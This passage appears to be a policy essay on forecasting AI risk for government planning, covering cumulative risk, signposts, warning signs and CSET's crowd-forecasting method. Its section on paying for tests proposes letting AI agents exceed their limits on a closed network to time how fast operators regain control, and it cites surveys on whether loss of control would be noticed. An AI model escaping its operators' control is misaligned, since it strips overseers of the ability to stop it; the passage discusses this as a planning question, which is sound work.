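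Risk also builds up during a delay. If the chance of a serious attack is f each year and the years are independent, the chance of at least one in T years is 1 − (1 − f)^T. At 3 percent a year, that is 14 percent over 5 years. Tetlock and colleagues found that forecasters who saw a real risk over 5 years tended to raise their estimates too little for 10 and 25 years, so planners should calculate the cumulative risk explicitly.

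### Pay for tests that could settle a dispute

The same figures set an upper limit on a test's value. In the example, even a perfect test would be worth no more than 23 points. Tests also help only with disagreements about facts.

The disagreement over controlling AI agents is a good one to test. About half of the practitioners' cyber group thought that regaining control of a runaway agent depends on how people build it, while 26 percent thought it would be difficult or impossible. A government could let agents of several designs exceed their limits on a closed network and time how long operators took to stop them. If some designs worked reliably and others failed, those who said it depends on the design would be right, and officials would know which designs to buy.

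In the foreword to the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, Reiner and Shanahan urge investment in testing inside and outside government, which could resolve the disagreement over whether people would notice a loss of control in time. But results from current models may not hold for later ones, so the government would have to repeat the tests with each generation.

A government could also test part of the dispute over concentration by paying a small team to match last year's best model as cheaply as possible. If the cost fell by 90% in a year, diffusion would look more likely, at least for abilities a year behind the frontier.

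### Agree on signposts in advance

Signposts let a government change course without repeating the whole argument. Brandt and Segal's list of events that would change respondents' forecasts is a good source of them, but each signpost needs exact wording, a person who decides whether it has happened, and an action that follows. A government that had chosen Harden might agree on a signpost like this one.

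| Signpost | Evidence for | Agreed action |
|---|---|---|
| A freely downloadable model matches the best closed model on three named tests for six months | Many builders | Keep hardening, cancel plans for a treaty limited to a few states |
| A government takes over a leading AI lab | Few builders | Move a quarter of the budget to bargaining |
| Only two developers can pay for the next generation of models | Few builders | Move half the budget to bargaining |
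| None of these by the end of 2028 | Neither | Repeat the poll and revise the payoffs |

A planner also has to decide how strong the evidence must be before changing policy. If the probability of few builders starts at 46 percent, an event 1.2 times as likely with few builders as with many would raise it past 50 percent and change the best policy to Mix. An event 1.7 times as likely would change it to Bargain. A government that always followed the table would therefore keep changing policy on weak evidence. If changing policy is expensive, it should wait for stronger signposts. A signpost three times as likely with few builders as with many would raise the probability to about 72 percent, well above both thresholds.

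Forecasts can show whether a signpost is likely to appear in time. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 25 percent chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial release of an AI system by 2028, and a 75 percent chance by 2034. Such a restriction would be a poor trigger for anything a country needs by 2027.

### Do not depend on a warning

Warning signs can be useful, but a plan should still work if none appear. When Tkeshelashvili and colleagues asked practitioners whether reliable warning signs would precede an AGI-like system, 39 percent were confident that they would and 39 percent were sceptical. Only 5 percent were very confident. Respondents also said that no institution has a procedure for acting on a sign that people are losing control of AI.

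A plan that starts with a warning works only if the warning comes, officials recognise it, and they then act in time. If the chances of these three steps are 50, 60 and 50 percent, each assuming the previous step happened, the plan works only 15 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5). Better monitoring could raise the second figure, but even if officials always recognised the warning and acted in time, the plan would work only 50 percent of the time.

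The absence of a warning is also less reassuring than it seems. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that an AGI-like system will arrive next year, that warning signs would appear first in half of the cases where it does, and that false alarms never happen. If no sign appears, the chance falls only to 11 percent.

Preparations that take years should therefore start on a fixed date. These might include training inspectors, passing emergency laws and separating nuclear warning systems from other networks. A warning can bring the later steps forward, but the lack of one should not delay them. A fixed date may mean spending some money early, but it keeps the government from waiting for a signal that, if the sceptical practitioners are right, will never come.

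### How CSET turned scenarios into forecasts

Many scenarios are too vague to watch for. No one can directly observe "rising tension between the United States and China," for example. A scenario for five years ahead is also hard to forecast as a whole. Page and colleagues tried to solve both problems with Foretell, a platform that had about 1,000 registered forecasters, mainly graduate students.

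They started with three scenarios for 2025. In the first, tension with China rose and the American AI industry grew. In the second, tension rose while the industry declined and relied more on defence money. In the third, tension eased, the industry boomed and more people worked remotely. They then took five steps.

1. **Break each scenario into predictors**, the trends that would come before it, such as rising US–China tension.
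2. **Find measurable indicators for each predictor.** For tension, they used trade, visas for Chinese citizens, American opinion of China, and Chinese incursions into Japanese airspace.
3. **Collect past figures and ask the crowd for future ones.** The crowd expected US–China trade of $505 billion in 2021.
4. **Compare the crowd's forecast with a projection of the past trend.** The trade forecast was $142 billion below the projection. They divided this by the width of the projection's 95 percent interval, $156 billion, to get 0.9. This makes a steady indicator comparable with an erratic one.
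5. **Combine the results.** The four indicators of tension scored 0.9, 1.1, 0.5 and 0, an average of 0.6.

The crowd expected more tension and more defence spending on AI than past trends implied, so Page and colleagues concluded that the two scenarios with rising tension were the most likely. But remote technology jobs, a predictor of the scenario in which tension eased, scored 5.2, far more than any other predictor. A simple average of each scenario's predictors would have ranked that scenario first. Page and colleagues chose not to calculate overall scores because errors in choosing and weighting the predictors would have outweighed any insight. That was sensible, but it means their conclusion rested on judgement as well as on the crowd's numbers.

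In March 2021, CSET reported that the crowd's forecasts had outperformed projections from historical data. The comparison covered only CSET's first 16 resolved questions of this kind, and it came during the pandemic, when past trends were probably easier to beat than usual.

CSET next applied the idea to an ongoing disagreement over whether relations between the US Department of Defense and Silicon Valley would improve. As *What is the Future of the U.S. Department of Defense-Silicon Valley Relationship?* describes, CSET surveyed 17 people with a professional interest in the subject before consulting the crowd. Its *Issue Campaigns* page then compared the optimists, the pessimists and the crowd on each factor. A planner could make the same comparison for the 46 to 54 split to find out whether the camps disagree about the cost of computing, the quality of free models or something else.

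In *Wisdom of the Crowd as Arbiter of Expert Disagreement*, Page (2021) acknowledged that crowd forecasting was not yet a regular part of policymaking. According to CSET, the crowd forecasting project Foretell became part of INFER, a forecasting programme meant to support US government decisions, in January 2022.

The remaining obstacle may be getting officials to use forecasts, more than making the forecasts accurate. *Collaborative Intelligence*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, criticises earlier government forecasting tournaments for choosing questions that were easy to settle over ones that were relevant to policy. It recommends a simple way for officials to request forecasts, and a review of whether the forecasts affected their decisions.

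### Whether long-range forecasts are good enough

A sceptic could reject all of this by arguing that nobody can forecast world politics ten years ahead, because small accidents change the course of events and their effects compound. Tetlock and colleagues tested that view with forecasts they collected in 1988 and 1997 but could not score until 2022.

Specialists and other well-educated forecasters estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers, or to have their borders change, within 5, 10 and 25 years. The specialists did clearly better on nuclear weapons. When they gave a country more than a 50 percent chance of becoming a nuclear power, they were wrong 23 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for the others. They had no advantage in forecasting border changes.

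Sceptics can reply that the researchers chose slow-moving subjects in a fairly calm period, and that many of the questions were easy, such as whether Sweden would build a bomb. Tetlock and colleagues answer that even when they counted only the countries that did go nuclear as hard cases, the nuclear specialists kept their lead. But the 1988 group had only 4 nuclear specialists and the 1997 group only 11, so the result shows that long-range skill is possible without showing how common it is.

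Predicting how many developers will build frontier AI is more like predicting how many countries will have nuclear weapons than predicting border changes, because frontier AI requires expensive equipment that governments can partly track. But AI changes much faster than nuclear technology, and a cheaper training method could make that equipment less important. The nuclear result is therefore only mildly encouraging for forecasts of AI in 2035.

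The better reply to the sceptic is that a planner can't avoid forecasting. A government that spends everything on hardening is acting as if, given the payoffs in the example, the chance of few builders were below 50 percent, even if no one has written that down. It also doesn't need an exact probability, since any figure from 0 to 50 percent leads to the same choice.

The sceptic could then use the regret rule, which needs no probabilities but still depends on the payoffs. The payoffs are themselves forecasts of how well each policy would work in each future, and the surveys of practitioners and foreign-policy experts did not collect them. In the example, lowering Harden's payoff with many builders from 80 to 76 would make Mix the better choice at 46 percent.
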